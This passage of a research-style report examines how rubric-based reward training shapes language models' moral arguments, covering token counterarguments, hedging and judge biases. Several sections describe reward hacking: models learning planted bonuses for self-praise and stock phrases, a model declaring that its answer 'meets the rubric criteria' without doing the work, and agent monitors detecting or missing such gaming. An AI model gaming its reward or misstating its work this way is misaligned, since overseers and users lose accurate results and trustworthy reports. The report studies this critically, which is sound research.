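Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and α sets the size of the bonus. In the main runs α was 0.5, half the value of a perfect rubric score. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical conversations and instruction-following tasks, with one planted bias in each run. They dated the start of gaming to when both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had passed certain thresholds.

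| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Step at which gaming began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring tone | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Reassuring tone | Instructions | never | – |
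| Three-part format | Medical | never | – |

The odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, before any gaming, is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. Within each task, gaming started later for features with lower ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces the features they happen to contain. Self-praise, such as a closing remark that the response meets the user's needs, was more common in poor answers, so the model took much longer to start using it for the bonus. The researchers suspect that the two features the model never adopted were too rare in their tasks for it to come across them in time.

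Once gaming began, how fast it spread depended mainly on how easy the feature was to write. In most runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The three-part format spread much more slowly. When asked to use it, Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made gaming start earlier but barely changed how quickly the format spread.

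The planted biases also did lasting damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but only 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The words and tone biases did less damage, leaving the score slightly above 42.8.

If these results carry over to arguments, models would learn early to exploit a judge that gives too much credit for phrases like "critics may object", which are common in good arguments and which any language model can write. Larger models would presumably also have little trouble producing a fixed three-part structure, which many essays already have. Both inferences go beyond the experiment, which used large, artificial bonuses for features that a second judge could detect. The clean rubric score also came from a language model, though when two of the researchers rescored responses from 24 training steps,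 their scores differed from the judge's by only 0.095 on average.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could work out from the training log when gaming had begun. The agent could read prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores and run its own analyses, but it could not see the bonus. Its best version detected gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of when the gaming began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which examined a fixed sample of checkpoints one at a time, missed three of the six. Gaming can easily be missed this way, since a response that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless until one notices that nearly every response late in training ends the same way.

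The agent sometimes identified when gaming began but mistook its cause. In the medical run, one version dated the start of self-praise to within one step but labelled the problem a formatting template. The test also couldn't show how often the agent raises false alarms, because gaming had occurred in every run it examined. Perfunctory counterarguments would be harder to catch than a stock closing phrase, because their wording can vary freely and the agent would have to judge whether each objection affects the argument.

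### Has anyone run the experiment on arguments?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on a checklist of informal-logic criteria and then tested whether its arguments supported their conclusions better. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to arguments in other ways, sometimes with a correct answer to train towards. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), a model writes arguments for and against a factual claim and is rewarded when they lead to the right verdict. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) describes training a model to analyse arguments in scientific texts, with a reward based on both correct answers and checks on the reasoning. Neither kind of reward would work for arguments about opt-out donation, because there is no agreed verdict on it.

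Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on appropriateness, one dimension of the 2017 taxonomy. The model suggests edits to human-written arguments, and a classifier scores how appropriate the result is. An edit counts only if it is fluent, resembles a human edit and stays close to the original meaning. Earlier systems that rewrote whole arguments for appropriateness had often changed their meaning. The new reward guards against that, but it has no term for how well an argument is supported, so a politely worded argument with weak reasons can earn full marks.

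The closest experiment is in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind paper by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026). They trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of each of five ethical theories, then judged its own arguments in pairs. The judging instructions listed all fifteen dimensions of the taxonomy, with questions about whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient and whether the argument rebutted foreseeable objections. However, the reward came only from the judge's overall preference, not from scores on the individual dimensions.

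The arguments became more commanding. Between the model's first and second pass through the dilemmas, "must" and "should" became more frequent, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. The reward favoured words like "must" and "should" more strongly than any other feature De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked. The drop in concessions is unexpected because the judge was told to consider rebuttals, and a model gaming that item might have added token objections. Gaming may therefore look different when the judge gives an overall preference than when it uses a checklist that gives a point for every objection.

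Training made the model's moral verdicts steadier but not better. On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It was no less likely to side with whoever was telling the story. Two variants of the training, one with synthetic dilemmas, also made verdicts steadier without improving judgement, though the researchers ran each version only once.

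These results don't establish whether the arguments got worse. Picking the moral of a fable is a different skill from supporting a conclusion, and nobody rated the trained model's arguments by hand. The reward compared each argument only with others written at the same point in training, so it can't be used to compare later arguments with earlier ones. The drop in uses of "because" doesn't prove that support declined either, since a sentence can give a reason without the word, as in "Many willing donors never register, so their organs go unused."

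## When is a counterargument in a model's text only a token?

In Version B of the organ donation argument, the objection is unnamed "ethical concerns", and the only reply is that they "do not outweigh the benefits". This is a token counterargument, an objection that appears in a text but doesn't affect the argument. Usually the objection is too vague to weaken the conclusion, the writer never answers it, or the answer is only an assertion.

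Performative balance is a similar fault spread over a whole text. The writer lists considerations on several sides without weighing them, as in "Supporters point to the lives saved, critics point to personal autonomy, and society must find the right balance." A judge that only checks whether a text mentions opposing views will reward both faults.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a token from an objection that does some work:

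1. Does anyone hold the objection?
2. Does it hit a premise or the inference?
3. Does the reply add a reason?
4. Would the conclusion, or the strength of the case for it, change if the objection were sound?

*"Reasoning" with Rhetoric* (2024), a study of machine-written counterarguments, uses Walton's division of objections into undermining, undercutting and rebutting. An undermining objection denies a premise, an undercutting one denies that the premises support the conclusion, and a rebutting one gives a reason for the opposite conclusion. "An opt-out rule would make people trust hospitals less" is a rebutting objection to Version A. It doesn't contradict any of Version A's claims, but it could still weaken the inference, because reasons that are sufficient on their own may not be sufficient once there is a reason against the conclusion.

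Short replies are harder to judge. Suppose a third writer writes, "Some believers fear that the rule would force them to donate, but they can register a refusal." The objection is weak because it rests on a misunderstanding of the rule, and the writer answers it in only half a sentence.

| Test | Version A | Version B | One-line dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone hold it? | Yes. That silence is not consent is a familiar objection to opt-out rules. | Unclear. The text names no particular concern. | Yes, if some believers do misunderstand the rule. |
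| Does it hit a premise or the inference? | Yes. It denies that being able to opt out makes the rule fair. | No. It isn't aimed at either reason. | Yes. It denies that objectors can opt out. |
| Does the reply add a reason? | Yes. The state would write to every adult and doctors would ask the family. | No. It asserts that the concerns weigh less. | Yes. Believers can register a refusal. |
| Would anything change if it were sound? | Yes. The state could not take organs by default. | Unclear. There is no definite claim to be sound or unsound. | Yes. A rule that forced people to donate would be much harder to defend. |

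The one-line dismissal is not a token, because it gives the reader a reason to reject the objection, even though that reason may only repeat a point made earlier in the essay. If the writer had answered the same objection with "but this concern is overstated", the sentence would have been about as long but would have given no reason. Length is therefore a poor guide to whether a counterargument is a token.

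None of the tests is enough on its own. The claim that an opt-out rule would bankrupt every hospital would change the conclusion if it were sound, but few people, if any, would believe it. A judge that fills in missing content, as the weak judge did in the medical training runs, could also supply the consent objection itself and credit Version B with it.

Even together, the four tests assess only the objections a writer includes. An essay that answered the believers' fear and ignored the question of consent would pass all four while avoiding the harder objection. To notice the omission, a judge has to know the debate and decide which objections deserve a reply. Govier thought this was the arguer's job too. If a criterion gives the same credit for any objection, training can teach a model to pick one that is easy to answer.

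### "Rebut" and "consider"

How much a model must do to earn the point for objections depends on how the criterion is worded. The relevant dimension in the 2017 taxonomy is global sufficiency, which researchers have since described to judges in quite different ways. The definition in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) requires that an argument "adequately rebuts those counterarguments to it that can be anticipated". The plainer version that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues wrote for students requires only that the reasons "consider any counter-arguments that may arise".

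Version B fails the stricter definition because it rebuts nothing. It arguably meets the looser student definition, since saying "these concerns deserve respect" is a way of considering them. Read literally, the word "any" in that definition could even give Version B the higher score. Version A deals with one objection and could lose marks for leaving out others, whereas Version B's "ethical concerns" is vague enough to cover every moral objection to the rule.

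Just before the stricter definition, Ocampo and colleagues ask the judge which of two arguments "better anticipates or refutes counterarguments". Because of the "or", an argument that mentions an objection without refuting it could still win the comparison, even though a mere mention would not satisfy the definition. The judge has to reconcile the two.

Spelling out criteria in a prompt doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge of arguments. Ocampo and colleagues had twelve open models compare pairs of arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. One prompt spelled out the criteria for each quality, while another simply asked which argument was stronger in that respect. The detailed prompt did not consistently bring the models' verdicts closer to those of human crowdworkers, and agreement was sometimes lower. The human verdicts were also uncertain, because only one crowdworker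 had judged each pair.

People also find rebuttal hard to rate. The study by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On global sufficiency, alpha was 0.17 for the three experts and 0.27 for the students, tied for the lowest of the fifteen dimensions in each group. Yet the experts gave identical ratings to 136 arguments on this dimension, more than on any other. Both results can hold if most arguments got the same rating, because much of the agreement would then be expected by chance. One possible explanation is that many short posts from debate websites contain no rebuttal, which is easy to agree on, while experts differ over whether a rebuttal is good enough when there is one. A trained model will nearly always include a rebuttal, so the judge would almost always have to decide whether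 it is good enough.

A rubric could include these tests. For the organ donation essay, it might require the writer to name an objection that opponents of the rule actually hold, identify the reason in the essay that the objection threatens, and give a reason against the objection. These requirements would work better as three separate items than as one compound criterion.

Mentioning an objection and refuting it also affect human audiences differently. In a 1999 meta-analysis of experiments on persuasive messages, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided ones. A criterion that only requires a mention can therefore reward a change that makes a message less convincing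 to people. A persuasive message isn't necessarily well supported, and a token reply such as "these concerns do not outweigh the benefits" falls somewhere between refuting an objection and leaving it unanswered. But these findings are a second reason, besides gaming, to score mentions and refutations differently.

### How models' essays compare with people's

The largest comparison is Kim, Chang and colleagues' *Argument Collapse* (2026). They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the New York Times and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the Boston Review. They then had five commercial or open models from different companies write 23,381 essays on the same questions.

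In the 97 Times debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong stance for or against, compared with 63.4% of the essays that models wrote from the question alone. Most of the gap came from model essays that took a side weakly, since the shares that took no side were similar (9.4% for models and 7.2% for humans). Asking the models for a varied set of essays raised their share of strong stances only to 66.4%. A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 70% of the 20 essays that the researcher labelled independently.

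One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument, while the others wrote about topics such as religious purification rituals and cultural differences in hygiene. The concession about basic hygiene barely weakens the argument, though it looks balanced, because hardly anyone who thinks Americans are obsessed with cleanliness wants them to stop washing their hands.

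Kim and colleagues also found that models relied more than people did on general reasons and on hedged statements that balance several interests without committing to a specific action. People more often cited a particular case or proposed a concrete measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. In the Times essays, the models went straight from a supporting paragraph to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people, who were more likely to add further support.

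A smaller study seems to show the opposite. In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) compared 145 essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics. GPT-4 used 7.46 hedges, such as "perhaps" and "in my view", per 1,000 words, while the students used 21.25. It also used fewer boosters, which are words that express certainty, with 3.05 per 1,000 words compared with the students' 9.88.

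Jiang and Hyland counted words that express the writer's attitude, while Kim and colleagues assessed the whole essay's position and the kinds of reasons in it. One of Kim and colleagues' examples of a hedged generality, a model's claim that a global framework "must guarantee surrogates comprehensive medical care", contains no "perhaps" and would probably not add to a count of hedges. The prompts also differed. Jiang and Hyland asked GPT-4, by now an old model, for a persuasive style, which may have discouraged hedging. The Times had invited its human writers to contribute to a debate, whereas the models received only the question, which may have made them less likely to take a firm position.

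Neither result measures how many of the counterarguments were token ones. The strength of an essay's stance doesn't show whether it answers objections well or dismisses them by assertion. Kim and colleagues labeled paragraphs by role, including counterclaim, rebuttal and concession, but those labels don't indicate whether a rebuttal contains a good reason. To count the token counterarguments, someone would have to apply something like the four tests to each objection in both sets of essays.

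Earlier work on counterarguments compared whole texts written against a given claim, which is a different task from raising an objection to one's own view. In *"Reasoning" with Rhetoric*, GPT-3.5 wrote more persuasive and relevant counterarguments than earlier systems that used the same evidence, but readers still usually preferred those written by people. The result is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that having the evidence is different from making a good reply with it.

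### What even-handedness graders give credit for

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 politically contentious topics, mostly from the United States. Each pair requested the same kind of text from opposite sides, such as two persuasive essays. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models, graded the responses on even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing perspectives, and refusals.

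Anthropic's main measure, even-handedness, assesses whether both sides got equally good help. It doesn't require either essay to mention an objection. Two equally one-sided essays can pass, and in principle so can two equally empty ones. A separate measure, opposing perspectives, covers counterarguments. Anthropic describes it as assessing whether a response includes "however" and "although" statements and whether it straightforwardly presents opposing views. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%.

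Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes the grading method. The grader rates a response's hedging, which includes opposing arguments, caveats and statements of uncertainty, from 1 to 5. A clear, confident argument gets 1, and a response with so much hedging that its position is hard to identify gets 5. A response counts as acknowledging opposing perspectives if the grader puts the probability that it deserves a 4 or 5 above 50%.

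On that scale, refuting an objection doesn't raise the score. An essay that stated the strongest objection to opt-out donation and answered it convincingly might well score low, because it would still be a clear and confident argument. An essay that surrounded every claim with caveats would score high even if it answered no objections. One token objection probably wouldn't be enough for a 4, but performative balance throughout the text could be. The scale may still be a good measure of hedging, and Anthropic treats even-handedness as the primary measure, but the percentages are a poor guide to how well the models handle counterarguments.

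The percentages also depend on which model grades. Anthropic had to lower Claude's probability cut-off for opposing perspectives from 0.5 to 0.1 to match its verdicts as closely as possible to GPT-5's. GPT-5 was apparently much more likely to rate a response as heavily hedged.

Graders also disagreed about token acknowledgments of other views. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed although one of them only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude marked these pairs down. Both graders had the same instructions, so the instructions alone did not determine whether politely declining to address the question counted as equal treatment.

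OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic written from different political perspectives. OpenAI wrote reference responses to illustrate its standards of objectivity and used them to develop its grading rubric. A reference response can show what a fair answer to a particular question contains, which is harder to convey with a general instruction to look for caveats. But a grader could still reward an answer that matches the reference's tone and lacks its substance.

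### When balance is right

Some balanced writing does serve the reader. Anthropic wants its models to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, partly because a model that subtly favoured one side would fail to respect users' independence. CHAI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* argues that it may be legitimate or even desirable for a chatbot to change people's minds with better arguments, but not by leaving out key information or perspectives. On a question like opt-out donation, where informed people disagree, an essay with no opposing considerations could mislead readers even if it supported its conclusion well.

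That is a good reason to include opposing views, but it doesn't excuse a list. Compare the sentence about supporters and critics above with this passage:

> An opt-out rule saves more lives only if many willing donors never register. It respects the dead only if silence can count as consent once the state has given everyone fair warning. Someone who accepts both claims has good reason to support the rule. Someone who thinks that only an explicit yes gives permission should reject it, however many lives it would save.

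Each consideration in the passage affects what the reader should conclude, even though the passage doesn't choose a side. If few willing donors failed to register, the case for the rule would be weaker, and if only explicit consent counted as permission, it would fail. In the list, a writer could replace personal autonomy with public cost and still end with "society must find the right balance". Warranted balance shows the reader what the disagreement depends on. It may also include a verdict, stated with as much confidence as the considerations allow.

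People who hold the views a text describes can help check it. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support. This is stricter than asking whether anyone holds the objection, because it would also catch a writer who had picked a weak version of the other side's case. *A Large-Scale Human Evaluation of AI Responses* offers some evidence that such fairness is achievable. The study had people rate leading models' responses to Reddit prompts on 20 political issues. On every issue, a response could win high approval from both sides, even though they disagreed strongly.

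But approval has the same weakness as a checklist if it is the only test. A bland response can be acceptable to everyone because it makes no claim that anyone could dispute. There is also no neutral way to choose which perspectives to include. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) treats true neutrality as impossible and only approximations as practical. Checking how each included objection affects the argument is more feasible for a rubric than requiring a fixed number of sides.

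The right amount of balance also depends on the request. A survey without a verdict may be best for someone who wants an overview of the donation debate, but someone who asks for the best case for an opt-out rule needs a conclusion and answers to the main objections, which a list of perspectives would not provide.

### Is rubric training the cause?

The essay comparisons used finished models that developers had trained in many ways at once, so they can show how the models write but not why. Kim and colleagues suggest that alignment, the training that makes models helpful and acceptable to users, may favour safer and more widely acceptable arguments, but offer this only as one possible explanation.

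A judge using the fifteen dimensions of the 2017 taxonomy compared 550 pairs of human and model essays with equivalent main arguments, and favoured the model's essay in 96.2% of the debates. When the judge saw only the main arguments, the figure fell to 62.7%, so much of the preference seems to come from how the models developed and presented their case. Two reward models trained on human preferences favoured the models' essays in every debate, so the preference isn't limited to judges that use a list of criteria. Selecting for any of these scores would probably push a model further towards the kind of essay it already writes. But the preference could reflect real strengths, such as clear organization, and the comparison doesn't show whether the judges rewarded the way the essays handled objections.

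Some developers train for balance directly. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit certain character traits, including explaining different perspectives with nuance. This training could produce both warranted and performative balance. The reported results compare finished models from several companies, not the same model with and without the traits, so they can't separate the effect of this reward from other differences between the models.

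Experiments that compare a model before and after training have had mixed results. Concessions became rarer when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded moral arguments for being preferred overall. But in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the trained model met far more of the criteria for safety disclaimers. One stock sentence may be enough to meet a disclaimer criterion, and the same is true of a criterion that a model can meet by mentioning an objection. Training on such a counterargument criterion could therefore plausibly produce more token counterarguments, but the direct evidence so far is about disclaimers in medical advice.

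## Can hedges and familiar argument patterns pass for support?

A writer whose reasons are too weak for a conclusion can find better reasons or claim less. "An opt-out rule is certainly right" needs more support than "an opt-out rule is probably right", so a hedge can make an argument sufficient without new evidence. Good writers often hedge this way, and it is honest. But a hedge takes only a word to add, so a model trained on a sufficiency score might hedge everything.

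### Claiming less and claiming nothing

Suppose an essay's only evidence for opt-out donation is that donations rose in three countries after they adopted the rule. All three also hired more transplant staff in the same years. The writer could conclude any of the following:

| Move | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Overclaim | "Every state is therefore obliged to adopt an opt-out rule." |
| Honest hedge | "The rule may have caused part of the rise, so a state short of donors has some reason to try it. The extra staff could also explain the rise." |
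| Asserted sufficiency | "These three cases are more than sufficient to show that every state is obliged to adopt an opt-out rule." |
| Empty hedge | "It could be argued that an opt-out rule might, in some circumstances, have certain moral advantages." |

The honest hedge fits the evidence and shows the reader what is uncertain. Someone could investigate that uncertainty by finding a country that changed the rule without hiring anyone. The third conclusion repeats the overclaim and adds praise for the argument. The empty hedge is so weak that even a firm opponent of the rule could accept it.

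An empty hedge meets the definition of sufficiency. If one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first on any evidence. Weakening a conclusion therefore never makes it less well supported, and almost any premises are sufficient for a conclusion with almost no content. A judge that gives an empty hedge full marks for sufficiency is applying the criterion correctly, so the rubric needs another criterion, such as whether the conclusion answers the question. Wachsmuth and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, mention the related idea of evaluability, which an argument must have before anyone can soundly assess its logic. A conclusion that rules nothing out arguably lacks it.

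An honest hedge should also reflect real doubt, but the hedges that models add unprompted are a poor sign of it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. The wording scored 0.56 for telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

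Some of the questions did not specify what they referred to, so a model had to assume something to answer them. Only 5.7% of the answers to these questions first stated the assumption or noted the missing context. Moral questions often depend on an assumption too, such as whether silence can count as consent. An essay that stated its assumption would be more honest than one that repeated "perhaps" throughout, but the experiment did not include moral essays.

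### Learning to say that the reasons suffice

The earlier arithmetic suggested that a model might learn to write sentences like Version B's "Together these reasons are sufficient" instead of giving better reasons. Something similar happened in an experiment on science questions. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a large model read each question's rubric and write answers that would score well. They trained a smaller model to imitate those answers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on rubric scores.

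The large model had instructions not to mention the rubric. Even so, after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the small model's answers for referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. When prompted for a derivation in statistical physics, the small model wrote that its answer contained the full derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this answer a perfect score, but gave only 0.648 to a differently trained model that wrote out actual formulas.

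The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, instructing it to give no credit for such claims alone. The small model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, a loss of about 0.57 per flagged answer. The differently trained model had learned from the large model's word-by-word predictions on its own drafts. The same search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and its score hardly changed.

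Wang and colleagues suggest that imitation may have introduced the claims and the reward then reinforced them. That fits the experiments with planted biases, where models seemed to fail to discover a bonus if they rarely wrote the feature that earned it. Developers who train a model on essays written to satisfy an argument rubric could therefore teach it the habit before any reward is applied.

A missing derivation is obvious to anyone who looks for it. But in a moral essay, "these reasons are enough" is an ordinary sentence, and a good writer might follow it with an explanation, as in the better revision of Version A. A keyword search would flag the sentence whether or not an explanation follows, so a judge has to read what comes next.

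### Do judges reward "perhaps"?

Most of the evidence suggests they have the opposite effect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the early benchmark, which added phrases like "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers and tested whether five judge models changed their verdicts. On factual questions the judges also had the correct answer, so the phrases should have made no difference.

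GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly, but only 73.7% when they expressed doubt. For a small Llama 3 model, the figure fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Only GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of these answers with the doubt than without it. Most judges treated confident answers slightly worse than plain ones. Human judges hardly reacted to either doubt or confidence, and their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on those that expressed doubt.

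A penalty of this size can reverse a comparison between models. A larger Llama 3 judge preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% once GPT-4o's responses expressed doubt. Some of the added phrases were extreme, though. A judge might reasonably penalize "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" because it comes close to withdrawing the answer.

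Those judges are old, but later tests on reward models gave similar results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard. All five scored a blunt wrong answer above a wrong answer that expressed doubt, though a good reward model would do the reverse. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing a single direction from the models' internal representations, so much of it seems to be a response to the wording.

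The bias may come from the people whose choices train these models. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models ranked plain statements above emphatic ones and gave doubtful ones negative rewards, which suggests that human preference data is biased against uncertainty. EMBER's human judges may have avoided this bias because they could check each answer against the correct one, which nobody can do for a moral conclusion.

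The test closest to essay marking comes from hiring. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025), seven models scored interview answers on a five-point rubric. Each answer had a confident version and a hedged version with the same content. The confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, about a fifth lower. (The paper's figure of 25.6% seems to be the gap as a share of the lower score.) Kharchenko and colleagues point out that hedges are valuable in scientific writing but often count against a job candidate, so a judge might be more forgiving of a careful moral essay.

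None of these studies scored moral arguments, but their results are in the same direction as those of the moral-dilemma experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, where training made concessions rarer.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to research questions so that they made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Reward models and language-model judges both chose the vague versions more often than people did. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. The vague answers also touched on more aspects of the question, which may have made them look more complete.

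Optimization is therefore more likely to remove hedges like "perhaps" than to add them, without making the conclusion any less empty. The table's example of an empty hedge might lose marks for "could be argued" and "might". A model could instead write, "Opt-out donation reflects the values of solidarity and respect at the heart of a caring society", which has no hedges but commits the writer to very little. This would also help explain the earlier essay comparisons, in which GPT-4 hedged less than students but newer models relied more than people on general reasons.

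A rubric that gives a point for acknowledging uncertainty can push a model toward hedging instead of away from it. A stock sentence about moral complexity would then be as easy to add as the safety disclaimers were in the medical training runs.

To reward only honest hedges, a judge has to tell them from empty ones, and common grading instructions don't help. The prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026), like Anthropic's grader, counts caveats as hedging whether or not they are warranted. Models also rate such language differently from people. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), judge models' ratings of how decisive a text sounded correlated with human ratings at only 0.51 to 0.64. GPT-5, at 0.55, did worse than the older GPT-4o. A more workable criterion might require the writer to say what the doubt is about and how it limits the conclusion.

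### The right form with the wrong content

An argument can also look well supported because it follows a familiar argumentation scheme. Here are two invented arguments for the opt-out rule, the first an appeal to expert opinion and the second an analogy:

> The bioethicist Anna Lindqvist has studied consent for thirty years, and she says that opt-out rules respect the wishes of the dead. So they probably do.

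> Many employers enrol their staff in a pension and let them opt out, and nobody calls that theft. Taking organs from people who never opted out is no different.

The first argument names an expert and her field, reports her claim and draws a suitably modest conclusion, which is everything the scheme requires. But suppose Lindqvist wrote that opt-out rules respect the dead only if the state has told every adult about them, and that many bioethicists disagree even then. The argument would fail the critical questions about what the expert actually asserted and whether other experts agree. Neither failure is visible in the text, so a judge would have to look up her work or know the field to notice either one.

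The usual questions about an analogy are whether the two cases are alike in the ways that matter and whether a similar case came out differently. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, give the example of someone who skipped sunscreen yesterday, was fine, and concludes that a friend doesn't need it today. Here the questions are whether the weather is the same, whether their skin is similar, and whether sunscreen was ever needed on a day like this.

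The pension argument does badly on such questions. An employee who misses the form can leave the scheme later and owns the savings, whereas a dead donor can't change anything and gains nothing. Silence also doesn't count as consent in a similar case, since surgeons may not remove a living adult's kidney just because that person never objected. A defender could make a real argument by replying that the dead have weaker claims over their bodies than the living, but the invented paragraph has only the form of an argument.

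### Invented authorities and overlooked fallacies

Judge models can be swayed by references that support nothing. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen et al., 2024) compared human and model judges and, according to the summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), found vulnerabilities to misinformation, authority cues and attractive formatting. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) borrowed that paper's method for testing authority cues. It added book citations, web references and quotations from famous people to see whether judges changed their verdicts. It also tested fallacy oversight, which the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) defines as a judge's tendency to overlook logical fallacies or inconsistencies in what it evaluates.

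Citations still affect newer models. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fabricated ones or none. Either kind of citation raised the models' hallucination rate. The largest increase, of 3 to 22 percentage points, came when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Legal claims were less affected, and the prestige of the cited journal or conference made almost no difference. The results suggest that the presence of a citation affects these models more than the prestige of its source, but they don't show that an invented reference raises an essay's score, because the models were not marking arguments.

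A plausible explanation can have a similar effect without citing anyone. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges received the same image, question and answer with different accompanying text. An ordinary plausible explanation shifted their verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion. So a model might mislead a judge without producing anything that looks like manipulation. However, these judges were assessing answers about images, with the explanation as extra material, whereas in a moral essay the explanation is most of what the judge is supposed to assess.

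Telling judges to ignore all references would also be a mistake, because an accurate citation to someone who has studied donation rates supports a claim about those rates. The critical questions are meant to help judges distinguish that case from Lindqvist's.

### Can critical questions catch the imitation?

A developer could have one model write critical questions about an essay and a judge check whether the essay answers them. This may measure substance, since earlier research cited by Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that critical questions helped predict the grades of argumentative essays. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) proposed having models write the questions, but noted that the models also produced many questions that were not critical of the argument.

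To measure progress, Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 passages from sources including American presidential debates, a discussion of airline rules and the BBC radio programme *Moral Maze*. They produced nearly 5,000 questions using Walton's templates and a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers marked each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A question was useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, and invalid if, for example, it was general enough to fit any text.

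About 61% of the questions were useful. For *Moral Maze*, only 54% were useful and a quarter were invalid, the highest invalid share of any source. Only 25 passages came from the programme, so this is weak evidence that it is harder to ask good questions about moral debates.

The researchers then asked eleven models for three questions per passage. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced useful questions about 57% of the time, though newer models may well do better. In a 2025 shared task on the same data, the winning team used one small model to propose questions and another to select the most relevant (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*).

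Judging the questions was harder for the models than writing them. When models labelled questions directly, their agreement with people was no higher than 0.1 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached up to 0.57 when they only had to match a new question to one that people had already labelled. A newly written essay has no labelled questions to match against, so a check on it would depend on direct labelling, which these models did poorly.

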